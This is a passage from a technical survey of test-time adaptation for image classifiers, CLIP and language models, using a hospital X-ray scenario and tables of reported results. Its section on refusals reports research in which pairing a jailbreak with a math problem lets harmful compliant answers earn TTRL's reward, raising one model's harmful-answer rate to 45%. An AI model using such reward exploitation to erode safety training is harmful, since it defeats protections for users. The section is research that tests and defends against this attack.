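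A user with only API access to a model can send several altered copies of each image, such as crops or mirror images, and average the predictions. This needs no training data, although some versions use labelled source images to learn how to weight the copies. With 64 copies, a prediction from Clarifai would cost about 20 cents. In tests with ViT-B/16, simple averaging raised average accuracy by only 0.1 points. It helped considerably with two of the 15 corruptions, contrast and glass blur, but reduced accuracy on ten others.

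The same idea applies to text. In *Improving OOD Robustness via Background-Aware Test-Time-Augmentation in Black-Box and Resource Constrained Settings*, Song and colleagues use an open-weights language model to rewrite inputs for a frozen text classifier so that their background better matches the classifier's training data. Their method outperformed unconstrained rewriting.

DDA, the diffusion-based cleaning method, adds noise to each image and then denoises it, which should remove the corruption too. It needs only two API calls per image, but its diffusion model must be trained on source data and run locally. Running it took 12.7 seconds per image and 23 GB of memory. DDA raised average accuracy to 56.9%. It was the best black-box method on all three types of noise, with 64.7% accuracy on Gaussian noise compared with 56.8% for the unadapted model, but it reduced accuracy on fog from 65.7%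 to 45.0%.

*SteeringTTA* (2025) runs several denoising paths for each image and favours those that lead to confident classifications. On a paid API, each of these classifications would be another billed call. Like entropy, its reward also favours paths that lead to confident wrong answers. The tests used samples of only 100 images per corruption.

### BETA: guidance from a local model

*Adapting in the Dark* introduces BETA, a method that gets its gradients from a second model, the steering model, which the user downloads and runs locally. In the main experiments, the steering model was ViT-S/16, with 22 million parameters, and the model behind the simulated API was ViT-B/16, with 87 million.

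Simply using the steering model's gradient does not work. Zhang and colleagues temporarily gave themselves full access to the larger model and found that the two models' entropy gradients had a cosine of about 0.0006. BETA instead mixes the two predictions:

p_H = αp_S + (1 − α)p_B

Here p_S is the steering model's prediction for the prompted image, p_B is the API's, and α is 0.4. BETA adjusts the prompt to reduce the entropy of p_H, which splits into three parts:

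H(p_H) = αH(p_S) + (1 − α)H(p_B) + JS(p_S, p_B)

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of disagreement that is zero only when the two predictions are identical. It equals αKL(p_S‖p_H) + (1 − α)KL(p_B‖p_H).

Suppose the API gives an X-ray a 30% probability of disease and the steering model gives it 90%. The mixed probability is 54%, and its entropy is 0.13 + 0.37 + 0.19 = 0.69, where the last term is the disagreement between the two models. If the steering model gave 10% instead, it would be just as confident but would agree with the API that the patient is probably healthy. The first two terms would stay the same, the disagreement would fall to 0.03, and the total would be 0.53.

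The software can compute gradients only through the steering model, so it treats p_B as fixed and the middle term has no effect. Updates to the prompt therefore make the steering model more confident and bring it closer to the API's answer. A larger α gives a stronger gradient but makes the objective depend less on the API. Values between 0.3 and 0.5 worked about equally well.

This gradient omits the prompt's effect on the API's own prediction. Zhang's group argue that pixel changes that help one network should also help the other, because they tend to move the image closer to the clean images both networks learned from. This is plausible for something like low contrast, but they have not proved it.

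BETA needs two safeguards to keep the prompt from destroying the image's content:

- It updates the prompt only on images for which the steering model's entropy is below 90% of the maximum, and gives more weight to those with lower entropy.
- It penalises the KL divergence between the steering model's predictions with and without the prompt.

Without either safeguard, accuracy was 51.6%, below the unadapted model's. It was 60.2% with the filter alone, 59.7% with the penalty alone, and 62.6% with both. BETA also updates the steering model's normalisation layers by minimising entropy, with filters like those in ETA.

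The table shows accuracy in per cent on ImageNet-C at severity 5, with ViT-B/16 as the model to adapt.

| Method | Access | API calls per image | Gaussian noise | Fog | Contrast | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | Black-box | 1 | 56.8 | 65.7 | 32.6 | 55.5 |
| T3A | Grey-box | – | 56.4 | 68.5 | 38.3 | 56.9 |
| FOA, entropy only | Grey-box | – | 57.0 | 72.2 | 0.6 | 44.9 |
| LAME | Black-box | 1 | 56.5 | 63.1 | 24.7 | 54.1 |
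| CMA-ES | Black-box | 16 | 58.2 | 59.7 | 4.1 | 54.5 |
| RGF | Black-box | 16 | 59.6 | 63.4 | 26.8 | 56.0 |
| SPSA-GC | Black-box | 16 | 59.6 | 63.6 | 12.7 | 55.1 |
| Averaging 64 copies | Black-box | 64 | 55.4 | 60.0 | 49.6 | 55.6 |
| DDA | Black-box | 2 | 64.7 | 45.0 | 40.6 | 56.9 |
| BETA | Black-box | 1 | 60.5 | 66.1 | 53.4 | 62.6 |

BETA improved on the unadapted model for all 15 corruptions and came within about a point of SAR, a white-box method. Its accuracy was still 61.8% when the classes in each batch were very uneven, 61.5% when the corruptions followed one another without resets, and 59.3% with batches of four.

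On Clarifai's API, BETA gained 5.2 points of accuracy on the contrast corruption for $0.40, while gradient-free search needed over $100 for a similar gain. But $0.40 pays for only about 120 images, so the gain amounts to about six more correct classifications, and the 250-fold cost advantage is a rough figure. A larger test covered all 15 corruptions, with a budget of $5, or about 1,500 images, for each. Accuracy rose from 44.3% to 54.7%, which is much better evidence that BETA works on a real service. Gradient-free search was not included in that test because the budget was too small for it.

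### How much the second model contributes

BETA's user has two classifiers, and combining them can improve accuracy even if the prompt has no effect. The local steering model had 39.5% accuracy before adaptation, but SAR raised it to 57.4%, above the simulated API's 55.5%. On this benchmark, a user could therefore beat the unadapted API with the adapted local model alone, without paying for any API calls.

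Several experiments in *Adapting in the Dark* address this concern. Mixing the two models' predictions without a prompt gave 54.2% accuracy. Adapting the steering model separately and then averaging its predictions with the API's gave 57.1%, and training it to imitate the API gave 50.3%. BETA still reached 58.2% with a much weaker steering model, ViT-Tiny, which had 22.0% accuracy even after Tent adapted it. Such a poor classifier seems unlikely to add 2.7 points merely by having its predictions mixed with the API's, so the prompt probably does help.

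But these ablations do not show how much of the improvement comes from the changed input. BETA's published algorithm allows the final answer to come from either p_B or p_H, and in p_H the steering model has 40% of the weight. The averaging experiment also did not use the stronger 57.4% version of the steering model. A direct test would compare the accuracy of p_B alone with that of p_H on the prompted images. If p_B alone reached 62.6%, the improvement would have to come from the changed input.

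The hospital may not find a good public steering model for chest X-rays. Zhang and colleagues suggest building one from CLIP using only the class names. They tried this on photographs of skin lesions, with the medical model BiomedCLIP standing in for the API, and accuracy rose from 60.9% to 62.1%. They also warn that if the API assigns high confidence to a wrong class, the disagreement term pulls the prompt towards that class. Maharana and colleagues, whose survey appeared three months after BETA and shares three of its authors, still describe the strict black-box setting as largely an open problem.

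### When the API returns less, or the model changes

The calculations above assume that the API returns a probability for every class. Some services return only the top class, perhaps with a single confidence score. The user then cannot compute entropy or reweight the probabilities by class frequency. Zeroth-order search also gets almost no signal, because a small change to the prompt rarely changes the top class. BETA could treat the label as a prediction with 100% confidence, but doubtful answers would then influence the steering model as strongly as certain ones. A majority vote over altered copies would still work, as would the confusion-matrix estimate of class frequencies if the hospital has labelled source images to send.

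If a model replies in free text, the user must also match each reply to a class. If its replies vary, the user can ask the same question repeatedly and count the answers, but even after 100 calls, the estimated frequency of each answer has a standard error of up to five percentage points. The counts also measure only how consistent the model is, which may differ from how often it is right.

The provider might also replace the model without telling its users. A prompt, confusion matrix or confidence threshold fitted to the old model could then make the new one less accurate. The hospital could easily mistake the replacement for a change in its patients or scanner, since both can alter the outputs. It can tell them apart by regularly resending a fixed set of images without the prompt. If the service normally gives the same output for the same image, a change in these outputs must come from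 the provider. Sending 100 images a day would cost $0.32 at Clarifai's price. The hospital would need labels only to find out whether the new model is better or worse.

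## Language and vision-language models

Large pretrained models are probably the most common case in which a user has the weights but nothing else from training. OpenAI released the weights of the vision-language model CLIP without its training data, as Meta and Alibaba did with their language models Llama and Qwen. Few users could afford to repeat the training even with the data, so they need preparation-agnostic methods. If the provider keeps the weights private too, users need a black-box method such as BETA.

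CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which produce embeddings in the same space. To classify X-rays, the hospital would write one prompt per class, such as "a photo of a healthy lung" and "a photo of a diseased lung". CLIP then computes

p(c|x) ∝ exp(cos(v, t_c) / τ)

where v is the image's embedding, t_c is the embedding of the prompt for class c, and τ is a fixed temperature. The hospital can change the classes by writing new prompts, but CLIP is still sensitive to shift. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?*, measured the accuracy of its ViT-B/16 version. It was 66.7% on ImageNet, 47.9% on ImageNet-A (natural photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong) and 25.5% on average on ImageNet-C.

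### Test-time prompt tuning

*Test-Time Prompt Tuning for Zero-Shot Generalization in Vision-Language Models* (2022) introduced TPT, which adjusts the prompt separately for each image. In the usual setup, it works as follows:

1. Make 64 altered copies of the image, called views, by random cropping and flipping.
2. Classify every view and keep the 10% with the lowest entropy, which leaves six.
3. Average the six predictions.
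4. Compute the gradient of the average's entropy with respect to the embeddings of the words "a photo of a", and move them one step to lower it.
5. Classify the original image with the new prompt, then restore the old one.

The entropy of the average depends on whether the views agree as well as on how confident they are. If one view gives a 99% probability of disease and another gives 1%, each prediction has an entropy of 0.06, but their average has 0.69.

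Farina, Franchi and colleagues (2024), in *Frustratingly Easy Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models*, compared TPT with unadapted CLIP on ImageNet and four of its variants. TPT raised average accuracy from 59.1% to 62.4%. They also noticed that lowering the entropy of the averaged prediction usually favours the class that is already most probable, so the update rarely changes the predicted class. They proved that the predicted class stays the same as long as the update doesn't lower its probability too much.

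Their own method, ZERO, skips the update. It counts the top class from each of the same six views as one vote and picks the class with the most votes. It uses votes instead of averaging probabilities because cropping makes CLIP overconfident. Suppose two views of an X-ray give disease a probability of 99% and the other four give it 40%. The average probability of disease is about 60%, but the vote is four to two for healthy. If the two confident views are crops that misled the model, the vote gives the better answer.

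ZERO reached 64.0% on the five datasets. On ImageNet-A, it reached 61.4%, compared with 54.8% for TPT. It took 0.06 seconds and 1.4 GB of memory per image, while TPT took 0.57 seconds and 17.7 GB. On nine sets of more specialised images, such as flowers, cars and aircraft, TPT did slightly better, with 67.2% compared with 66.8% for ZERO and 66.0% for unadapted CLIP.

### Which step produces the gain

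*What Entropy-Based View Selection Cannot See* (Sukumar and Thayasiyam, 2026) varied one stage of this procedure at a time on ImageNet-A. Selecting views by entropy accounted for 18.94 points of accuracy, and the method of combining them accounted for 2.13. The gradient step changed the accuracy of the averaged prediction by −0.03 points, which is indistinguishable from no effect. So when TPT's new prompt improves the prediction for the original image, the improvement seems to come mostly from information already in the selected views.

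The gradient helps to explain this result. For the score z of class c in view j, it is

∂H/∂z_jc = −(1/N) Σ p_jc p_jk log(p̄_c / p̄_k)

where H is the entropy of the averaged prediction p̄, N is the number of views kept, and the sum runs over all classes k. The product p_jc p_jk is 0.25 for a view that is split evenly between two classes, but only about 0.01 for one that is 99% sure. The confidence filter therefore keeps the views that influence the update least.

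View selection also has a lot of room for improvement. In 49 to 73% of errors, the model classified at least one of the 64 views correctly. On these images, entropy ranked correct views above incorrect ones no better than chance. Choosing views by entropy gave 20.2% accuracy, compared with 17.2% for random choice and 84.0% for a selector given the labels. For the hospital, the model could confidently label a crop that misses a small tumour as healthy, and that crop could outvote the ones that contain it.

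Sukumar and Thayasiyam also tried favouring larger crops, since each crop's share of the image is already available. Combining crop size with entropy raised average accuracy over 15 datasets from 63.2% to 64.2%. However, they tuned two settings for this rule on labelled images and none for the baseline, and they could not explain why crop size helps.

Gradient updates can improve accuracy. Huang and colleagues found that increasing TPT from one step to 20 raised its accuracy from 52.0% to 56.1%, though it took 15 times as long. They also compared TPT and ZERO with other methods under one protocol, again with ViT-B/16. TPS learns a small shift for each class's text embedding, and BATCLIP updates weights inside the network. PromptAlign adds a loss that keeps image features close to statistics computed in advance, so it needs those statistics as well as the model. TDA uses a cache of earlier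 images. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Method | ImageNet-A | Average of four natural shifts | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted CLIP | 47.9 | 57.2 | 25.5 |
| TPT | 52.1 | 59.9 | 25.6 |
| TPS | 58.4 | 63.0 | 27.4 |
| PromptAlign | 53.5 | 60.9 | 28.8 |
| BATCLIP | 48.6 | 57.5 | 30.9 |
| TDA | 48.8 | 58.5 | 27.9 |
| ZERO | 56.1 | 60.9 | 23.0 |

ZERO still beat TPT on natural shifts, by a smaller margin than in its original tests, but it made CLIP worse on corrupted images. A plausible reason is that every crop of a noisy image is also noisy. BATCLIP did best in the last column, which is closest to the hospital's scanner problem. TPS's lead on natural shifts is less certain because in a separate benchmark, *The Illusion of Progress?*, it scored slightly below ZERO with a ResNet-50 version of CLIP.

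### Caches of earlier images

TPT and ZERO treat each image independently, whereas TDA keeps what it learns from the stream, without computing gradients. For each class, it caches the embeddings of images that CLIP confidently assigned to that class. It then raises the class's score for new images that are similar to the stored ones. An X-ray that matches both text prompts poorly may still resemble earlier X-rays from the same scanner. A second, "negative" cache lowers the scores of classes that the model is likely to confuse. Like T3A, TDA relies on predicted labels, but it adds the cache scores to the original classifier's scores instead of replacing the classifier.

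Caches did better than view selection on specialised images but worse on general photographs when Sheng, Liang and colleagues (2025) tested them with the ResNet-50 version of CLIP in *The Illusion of Progress?*. On ten specialised datasets, TDA, a cache method, raised average accuracy from 55.8% to 58.1%, compared with 57.8% for TPT, which uses view selection. A third of TDA's gain came from satellite images. ECALP, which spreads labels across a graph of stored images, reached 59.4%. On ImageNet and its variants, unadapted CLIP reached 44.2%, TDA 45.8% and ZERO, another view-selection method, 47.5%.

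These gains came with overconfidence. On the ImageNet datasets, average calibration error rose from 6.1% to 11.5% with TDA, 16.4% with TPT and 53.0% with ECALP. The temperature correction in *Respect Your Zero-Shot Uncertainty*, which restores the unadapted model's uncertainty, could reduce the overconfidence.

The benefits are less consistent for stronger or specially trained models. Sheng and colleagues tested SigLIP, a later vision-language model, which scores 69.0% on the ImageNet datasets without adaptation. TPT raised this by 0.9 points and ZERO by 4.5. On the specialised datasets, TPT gained only 0.2 points and ZERO lost 2.5. They also adapted a CLIP model trained to resist adversarial images. Five of the six single-image methods made it worse, while TDA improved it by 3.7 points. Farina and colleagues found that ZERO improved a larger CLIP model by 2.7 points, compared with 4.9 for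 the smaller one.

### Language models: learning from the input text

At test time, a language model can learn without labels from the text it reads and the answers it writes. Learning from the input text requires no pseudo-labels, because the text already contains the correct next word at each position.

TLM, a method from 2025, updates the model to lower its perplexity on the prompts it receives. For a prompt of n tokens (words or pieces of words), perplexity is

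exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(x_i | x_1, …, x_(i−1)))

If the model gives each token a probability of 5%, the perplexity is 20. If updates raise that probability to 10%, the perplexity falls to 10. Training on a hospital's questions could help the model predict local abbreviations and phrasing, which may improve its answers. But the loss is computed only on the question, so lower perplexity does not guarantee a better answer.

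TTARAG applies a similar loss to documents that a search system retrieves for a question. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Predict the Retrieval! Test Time Adaptation for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, split each passage at its first punctuation mark and train the model to predict the second part from the first part and the question q:

L = −Σ log P(second part | first part, q)

The model takes a few gradient steps on three such pairs, answers the question with the passages in its context, and returns to its original weights before the next question.

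The table shows accuracy in per cent without and with TTARAG. CRAG covers finance, sports, music, films and general questions, while the other two benchmarks are biomedical. Another language model graded the answers, and its grades matched those of human annotators on 98 of 100 examples.

| Model | CRAG | BioASQ | PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.8 → 31.9 | 55.6 → 75.0 | 46.6 → 57.4 |
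| Llama-2-7B | 27.8 → 30.5 | 54.1 → 71.8 | 47.6 → 54.0 |
| ChatGLM3-6B | 22.0 → 25.7 | 51.4 → 58.4 | 19.8 → 44.8 |

The gains on CRAG are small. Without any update, Llama-3.1-8B scored 31.6% when asked to reason step by step, almost the same as TTARAG. TTARAG took 2.45 seconds per question, compared with 4.32 for step-by-step reasoning and 0.36 for the plain model.

The biomedical gains are much larger, but they may not all come from medical knowledge. PubMedQA's questions are answered yes, no or maybe, so ChatGLM3's initial 19.8% is worse than random guessing. The unadapted model may often have failed to give a usable answer, and the updates may have partly corrected that. Training on unrelated passages for the same number of steps would help separate the two explanations.

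### Learning from the majority answer

TTRL, also from 2025, trains a model on its own answers with reinforcement learning. The model generates many answers to each question, and TTRL treats the most common one as correct. Answers that match it receive a reward of 1 and the others 0. A policy-gradient update then makes the rewarded answers more likely. TTRL keeps the updated weights for later questions, whereas majority voting alone only uses extra computation on the current one.

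*Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Khattar, Rashid and colleagues, 2026) ran TTRL on problems from AMC, a mathematics competition, with 64 votes per problem. After 250 training steps, single-answer accuracy had risen in all five models, for example from 24.0% to 37.7% for Qwen2.5-1.5B and from 22.0% to 31.5% for Llama-3.2-3B.

When the majority is wrong, the same update does harm. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time and gives one particular wrong answer 60% of the time. The wrong answer will win well over 90% of votes among 64 samples. Let p be its probability and z its log-odds. The expected reward is then p, and its gradient is

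dp/dz = p(1 − p)

With a learning rate of 1, the first step adds 0.24 to z and raises p from 60% to 66%. If the wrong answer keeps winning the vote, p reaches 89% after ten steps, and the model answers correctly only 11% of the time. A vote without training would also have given the wrong answer, but it would have left the model answering correctly 40% of the time.

On a question where the correct answer starts at 60%, the same ten steps would raise it to 89%. Average accuracy across one question of each kind stays at 50%. TTRL therefore improves accuracy when correct majorities are more common than wrong ones, or when learning on some questions helps with others. Khattar and colleagues cite earlier work that found such methods succeed only if the model can already solve many of the problems within several attempts.

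### Effects on refusals and other safety behaviour

Khattar and colleagues tested whether TTRL changes how often a model complies with jailbreaks, prompts designed to obtain harmful answers. TTRL on mathematics problems alone usually made little difference. The main exception was Llama-3.2-3B, whose compliance with one set of jailbreaks fell from 35% to 5%.

They then added about 50 other prompts to the AMC problems, either jailbreaks or ordinary instructions, and trained for 350 steps so that the model saw as much mathematics as before. The table gives AMC accuracy and the share of separate jailbreak prompts that produced a harmful answer, both in per cent.

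| Model | AMC before | AMC after TTRL | AMC after TTRL with jailbreaks | Harmful answers, jailbreaks added | Harmful answers, instructions added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 8.0 | 14.8 | 10.7 | 27 → 5 | 27 → 38 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 24.0 | 37.7 | 35.0 | 22 → 10 | 22 → 25 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 6.2 | 10.8 | 6.1 | 9 → 2 | 9 → 22 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 22.0 | 31.5 | 18.1 | 5 → 1 | 4 → 20 |
| Llama-3-8B | 6.5 | 14.0 | 9.0 | 1 → 1 | 1 → 3 |

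Adding jailbreaks mostly made the models refuse more, because refusals won the votes. It also reduced the gains in mathematics, and Llama-3.2-3B ended up worse than before TTRL. Some models fell back on stock phrases. Llama-3.2-1B often called a problem a classic and gave the answer 0. Adding harmless instructions made the models less safe, apparently because rewarding them for following these instructions made them more willing to follow harmful requests too.

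Khattar's group conclude that TTRL reinforces whatever behaviour is already dominant. On a different set of jailbreaks, this held for Qwen2.5-1.5B, whose rate of harmful answers rose from 82% to 94%. But Qwen2.5-0.5B's rate fell from 74% to zero, even though it complied with most of the prompts at first. This may be because the TTRL software counted the last token of each response as its answer, and refusals tend to end alike. Among 64 responses, 30 refusals with the same ending can outvote 34 compliant responses with different endings.

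An attacker can exploit the reward by putting a jailbreak and a mathematics problem in the same prompt and demanding answers to both. A response that complies with both can earn the reward for the mathematics. With such prompts, Llama-3-8B's rate of harmful answers rose from about 1% to 45%, and its AMC accuracy fell to 3.3%. Withholding the reward whenever the majority answer was not a number worked against separate jailbreaks in the one model tested, but it failed against the combined prompts because responses to them end in a number.

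These experiments did not measure honesty, but TTRL rewards a model for admitting uncertainty only if most of its answers already do so. They also used models with at most 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading models of 2026, and the gains in mathematics showed no clear trend with size. A stronger model's majority answer should be wrong less often, but the model should also have less room to improve. If it already answers a question correctly 95% of the time, TTRL can raise its accuracy on that question by at most five percentage points. If it consistently gives the same wrong answer to a question, TTRL would still reinforce that answer.

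## When unlabelled evidence can settle whether to adapt

Every adaptation method described so far helps on some streams and hurts on others. The hospital has to choose one, or keep the vendor's model unchanged, before it has any diagnoses to compare with the predictions. A poor choice may result from a poor selection rule, or from unlabelled images that don't contain enough information to choose correctly.

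### Different labels for the same images

Suppose a simplified X-ray model uses only whether the lungs look hazy or clear, and predicts disease when they look hazy. In the source data, half the patients were ill, and 90% of ill patients and 20% of healthy ones had hazy lungs. So 55% of the source images were hazy, and the chance of disease was 82% given a hazy image and 11% given a clear one. In the new stream, only 27% of images are hazy.

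Label shift could explain this. If only 10% of the new patients are ill, then 0.9 × 10% + 0.2 × 90% = 27% of images will be hazy. Covariate shift could explain it equally well, if the mix of images has changed but the probability of illness given a hazy or clear image has not. The table shows what each explanation implies for the vendor's model and for the same model reweighted by class frequency, which here classifies everyone as healthy.

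| True cause | Chance of disease if hazy | Error of vendor's model | Error after reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label shift | 33% | 19% | 10% |
| Covariate shift | 82% | 13% | 30% |

More images would not help the hospital tell the two explanations apart, because both predict the same stream, in which 27% of images are hazy.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proved a general form of this result. Even someone who knows the whole source distribution and the exact distribution of the new inputs can work out an arbitrary classifier's accuracy only if further assumptions leave a single possible p(y|x). Estimating accuracy is therefore as hard as finding the best predictor. Label shift is one such assumption, and covariate shift is another if the source data cover all the new inputs. But a method that estimates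 accuracy correctly under one can be wrong under the other, so no method works for every kind of shift.

Covariate shift is also a weaker assumption than it sounds, because a finite source sample shows how to label inputs only in the regions its examples cover. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010) considered two further assumptions, that the old and new inputs have similar distributions and that some available classifier has low error on both. They proved that covariate shift plus only one of these does not guarantee successful learning, whatever the algorithm. They also found pairs of tasks that can't be told apart without target labels, where reweighting the source examples to match the new inputs greatly improves learning in one task and badly damages it in the other. Their learner had labelled source data, which the hospital doesn't have.

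These are worst-case results. Dong and Liu (2025), in *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, instead average over the situations a learner might face. They start from a probability distribution over possible old inputs, new inputs and true classifiers, then update it on the observed data. The remaining uncertainty about the new labels sets a lower bound on any learner's error. For example, if two equally plausible classifiers disagree about an image, no learner can expect to be right about it more than half the time. Calculating this bound requires source data and a choice of starting distribution.

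Unlabelled data can show whether to adapt if we make stronger assumptions. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) assumes that the labels and a few input features change together, while the remaining features keep the same relation to both. The unlabelled data then determine the new distribution if the remaining features distinguish the classes well enough (formally, if certain source distributions, one per class, are linearly independent). This assumption might suit patient records in which only age and disease frequency have changed, but a new scanner probably affects too many pixels at once.

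### When the evidence identifies a best action

The hospital may be able to decide whether to adapt its model without knowing the model's accuracy. If recentring the features beats keeping the model unchanged under every plausible explanation of the stream, the hospital can recentre without knowing which explanation is true. *When Is Test-Time Adaptation Identifiable from Unlabeled Evidence?* (Jhawar and Wang, 2026) defines when such a choice is possible.

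They start with a fixed list of actions, which includes keeping the source model. A "world" consists of the joint distribution of images and labels and the way the images arrive, including batch size and order. Before choosing, a selector sees some summary of the unlabelled images, such as their average entropy. Let Q be the probability distribution of that summary, Θ(Q) the set of possible worlds that produce Q, and A*(θ) the set of actions with the lowest expected error in world θ. The best action is identifiable if at least one action is best in all of these worlds:

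∩ A*(θ) ≠ ∅, over all θ in Θ(Q)

Unlabelled evidence can settle whether to adapt when the same action is best in every world consistent with that evidence. Otherwise, every action is worse than some alternative in at least one of those worlds.

In the simplest failure, two worlds produce the same evidence but have different best actions. If the two worlds are equally likely, every selector picks the wrong action at least half the time. Suppose a selector adapts 70% of the time when it sees this evidence. It does so in both worlds, so it is right 70% of the time where adapting is best and at most 30% of the time where it isn't, which averages to at most 50%. A larger selector, or one trained on more data, has the same limit.

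If the evidence differs slightly between the worlds, the selector can do a little better:

P(wrong action) ≥ (1 − TV) / 2

TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the two worlds in the probability of any event in the evidence. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. With a TV of 0.2, a selector must be wrong at least 40% of the time. If a wrong choice always adds at least Δ to the error rate, the average loss is at least Δ(1 − TV)/2.

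Jhawar and Wang give an example with three kinds of input, which could be three kinds of X-ray:

| Kind of image | Share of stream | Source model predicts | Adapted model predicts | Ill in world A | Ill in world B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | Ill | Healthy | 25% | 75% |
| 2 | 25% | Healthy | Ill | 67.5% | 31.5% |
| 3 | 30% | Healthy | Healthy | 18.75% | 6.25% |

In world A, the source model's error is 0.45 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.675 + 0.30 × 0.1875 = 0.5625, and the adapted model's is 0.2500. In world B, the source model's error is 0.2100 and the adapted model's is 0.5275. The two worlds have the same images and differ only in how the labels relate to them. If the worlds are equally likely, always keeping the source model gives an average error 0.156 higher than choosing the better model in each world, and no selector that uses only the images can do better.

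The inequality is a standard result in statistics, as Jhawar and Wang acknowledge. It also assumes that the selector has no other reason to favour one world. A hospital has such a reason if it knows that it replaced its scanner last week and that its patients still come from the same clinics. It learns this from its maintenance log and referral records, not from the images. If this knowledge made one world 90% likely, the hospital could choose that world's best action and be wrong only 10% of the time.

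### A model of keeping or recentring

Jhawar and Wang use a one-feature classifier to show how the best action depends on the shift and the number of images. The two classes are equally common, and their feature values are normally distributed with means −μ and +μ and standard deviation σ. The source model predicts the positive class when the feature is above zero. A new scanner adds δ to every value. The operator can keep the threshold at zero or move it to the average feature value of n unlabelled images.

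Keeping the threshold gives the error

½ [Φ(−(μ + δ)/σ) + Φ((δ − μ)/σ)]

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. This error grows with the size of the shift. Recentring removes the shift but replaces it with the random error of the average, so its expected error doesn't depend on δ at all. The two curves cross at exactly one size of shift, which is approximately

√(μ² + σ²) / √n

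With μ = 2, σ = 1 and n = 32, the critical shift is about 0.40. Recentring then has an expected error of about 3.1%, regardless of the size of the scanner's shift. Keeping the threshold gives an error of 2.3% with no shift, 2.5% with a shift of 0.2, and 8.0% with a shift of 1. The operator should therefore keep the threshold when the shift is 0.2, even though the shift is real. Four times as many images would halve the critical shift to 0.20.

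Most of the random error comes from the mix of classes in the batch, which contributes μ² = 4 of the variance μ² + σ² = 5. If the batch contained equal numbers of each class, the critical shift would fall to about σ/√n, or 0.18. Batch statistics have the same problem when a batch contains too many healthy patients.

A permanent change in class frequencies is worse, because more images don't average it out. Suppose the scanner is unchanged but 75% of patients now belong to the positive class. The mean of the feature becomes 0.75 × 2 − 0.25 × 2 = 1, just as it would if the classes were balanced and the scanner had added 1. With enough images to estimate this mean exactly, the errors are:

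| Cause of the new mean | Threshold kept at 0 | Threshold moved to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner adds 1 to every value | 8.0% | 2.3% |
| Positive class rises to 75% | 2.3% | 11.9% |

Recentring goes in the wrong direction in the second case. When positive patients are more common, the classifier should need less evidence to predict the positive class, so the best threshold moves down to −0.27, where the error is 1.9%. An operator who sees only the mean cannot tell which row applies.

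An operator who looks at the whole distribution can tell the scanner shift from the change in class frequencies. After the scanner shift, the values form two equal peaks at −1 and 3, with a variance of 5. After the change in class frequencies, they form unequal peaks at −2 and 2, with a variance of 4. Richer evidence helps here because the two changes produce different images. It would not help with the three kinds of X-ray above.

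The model is much simpler than a neural network, and Jhawar and Wang warn against treating its recentring step as a stand-in for NEO or any other practical method. With real features, the peaks may also overlap too much to tell apart, and the scanner and the patients may both have changed.

### The order of images can reverse the best choice

Most selectors summarise the images without regard to their order, for example by averaging their entropy. Such a summary can omit relevant information if an adaptation method's success depends on order. Jhawar and Wang tested this on CIFAR-100-C, a version of CIFAR-10-C with 100 classes. They built 675 test streams from 15 corruptions, three severities, five kinds of stream and three random seeds, and compared five actions: no adaptation, Tent, DeYO, ROID and re-estimated batch statistics.

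Leaving the model unadapted was best in 339 of the 675 streams, ROID in 277, Tent in 34 and DeYO in 25. Re-estimating statistics was never best. In 270 matched pairs, both streams contained the same images, shuffled in one and correlated in the other. The best action differed between the two streams in 157 of these pairs. A second comparison used DomainNet-126, which contains photographs, paintings, sketches and clip art, with models trained on one style and tested on another. The best action differed in 33 of its 36 pairs.

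A selector that ignores order must make the same choice for both streams in a pair. One such selector is MORPHEUS, which predicts each method's performance from entropy or feature geometry before any adaptation. The table compares it with selectors given different summaries of the source model's outputs. Regret is the extra error, in percentage points, relative to always choosing the best action.

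| Selector | CIFAR-100-C regret | Best action chosen | DomainNet-126 regret | Best action chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always keep the source model | 4.98 | 50.2% | 1.93 | 45.6% |
| MORPHEUS, entropy | 4.14 | 53.0% | 4.89 | 46.7% |
| MORPHEUS, feature geometry | 1.17 | 67.6% | – | – |
| Detailed summary without order | 1.25 | 65.0% | 1.93 | 45.6% |
| Summary with order | 0.31 | 76.6% | 0.03 | 93.3% |

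The summary with order records how the model's outputs change over the stream. On DomainNet-126, the full version has 2,990 numbers, but a version with 11 did equally well. These 11 describe changes in entropy, confidence, predicted classes and average class scores over successive groups of 32 images. Even a linear model using them chose the best action in 92.2% of streams.

The DomainNet result is less impressive than it looks, because the selectors only had to detect whether a stream was correlated. All 36 correlated streams favoured the source model, and 48 of the 54 shuffled ones favoured ROID. A rule that kept the source model for correlated streams and used ROID otherwise would be right in 84 of 90 cases, the same 93.3%. The selectors also learned from labelled results on other corruptions or pairs of styles, and the hospital has no such results.

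The summary with order lost its advantage when Jhawar and Wang generated CIFAR-100-C streams at random instead of designing them around order. Its regret was 0.34 points, compared with 0.21 for the better version of MORPHEUS. Information about order helps when order separates the possible worlds, but otherwise it may only give the selector more to learn.

The best action can also change with batch size, so a method that wins a comparison at one batch size may be the wrong choice at another. In a smaller check on CIFAR-100-C, the best action at a batch size of 20 differed from the best action at 200 in half the cases. Between 200 and 500, it differed in 29% of cases.

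### One objective, many solutions

Even the right method may not determine the result. Entropy is the same for a 90% probability of disease as for a 90% probability of health, so a two-class model could reverse every prediction without changing its entropy. In a larger model, many weight settings can have low entropy, and the objective doesn't distinguish accurate settings from inaccurate ones, a problem known as underspecification.

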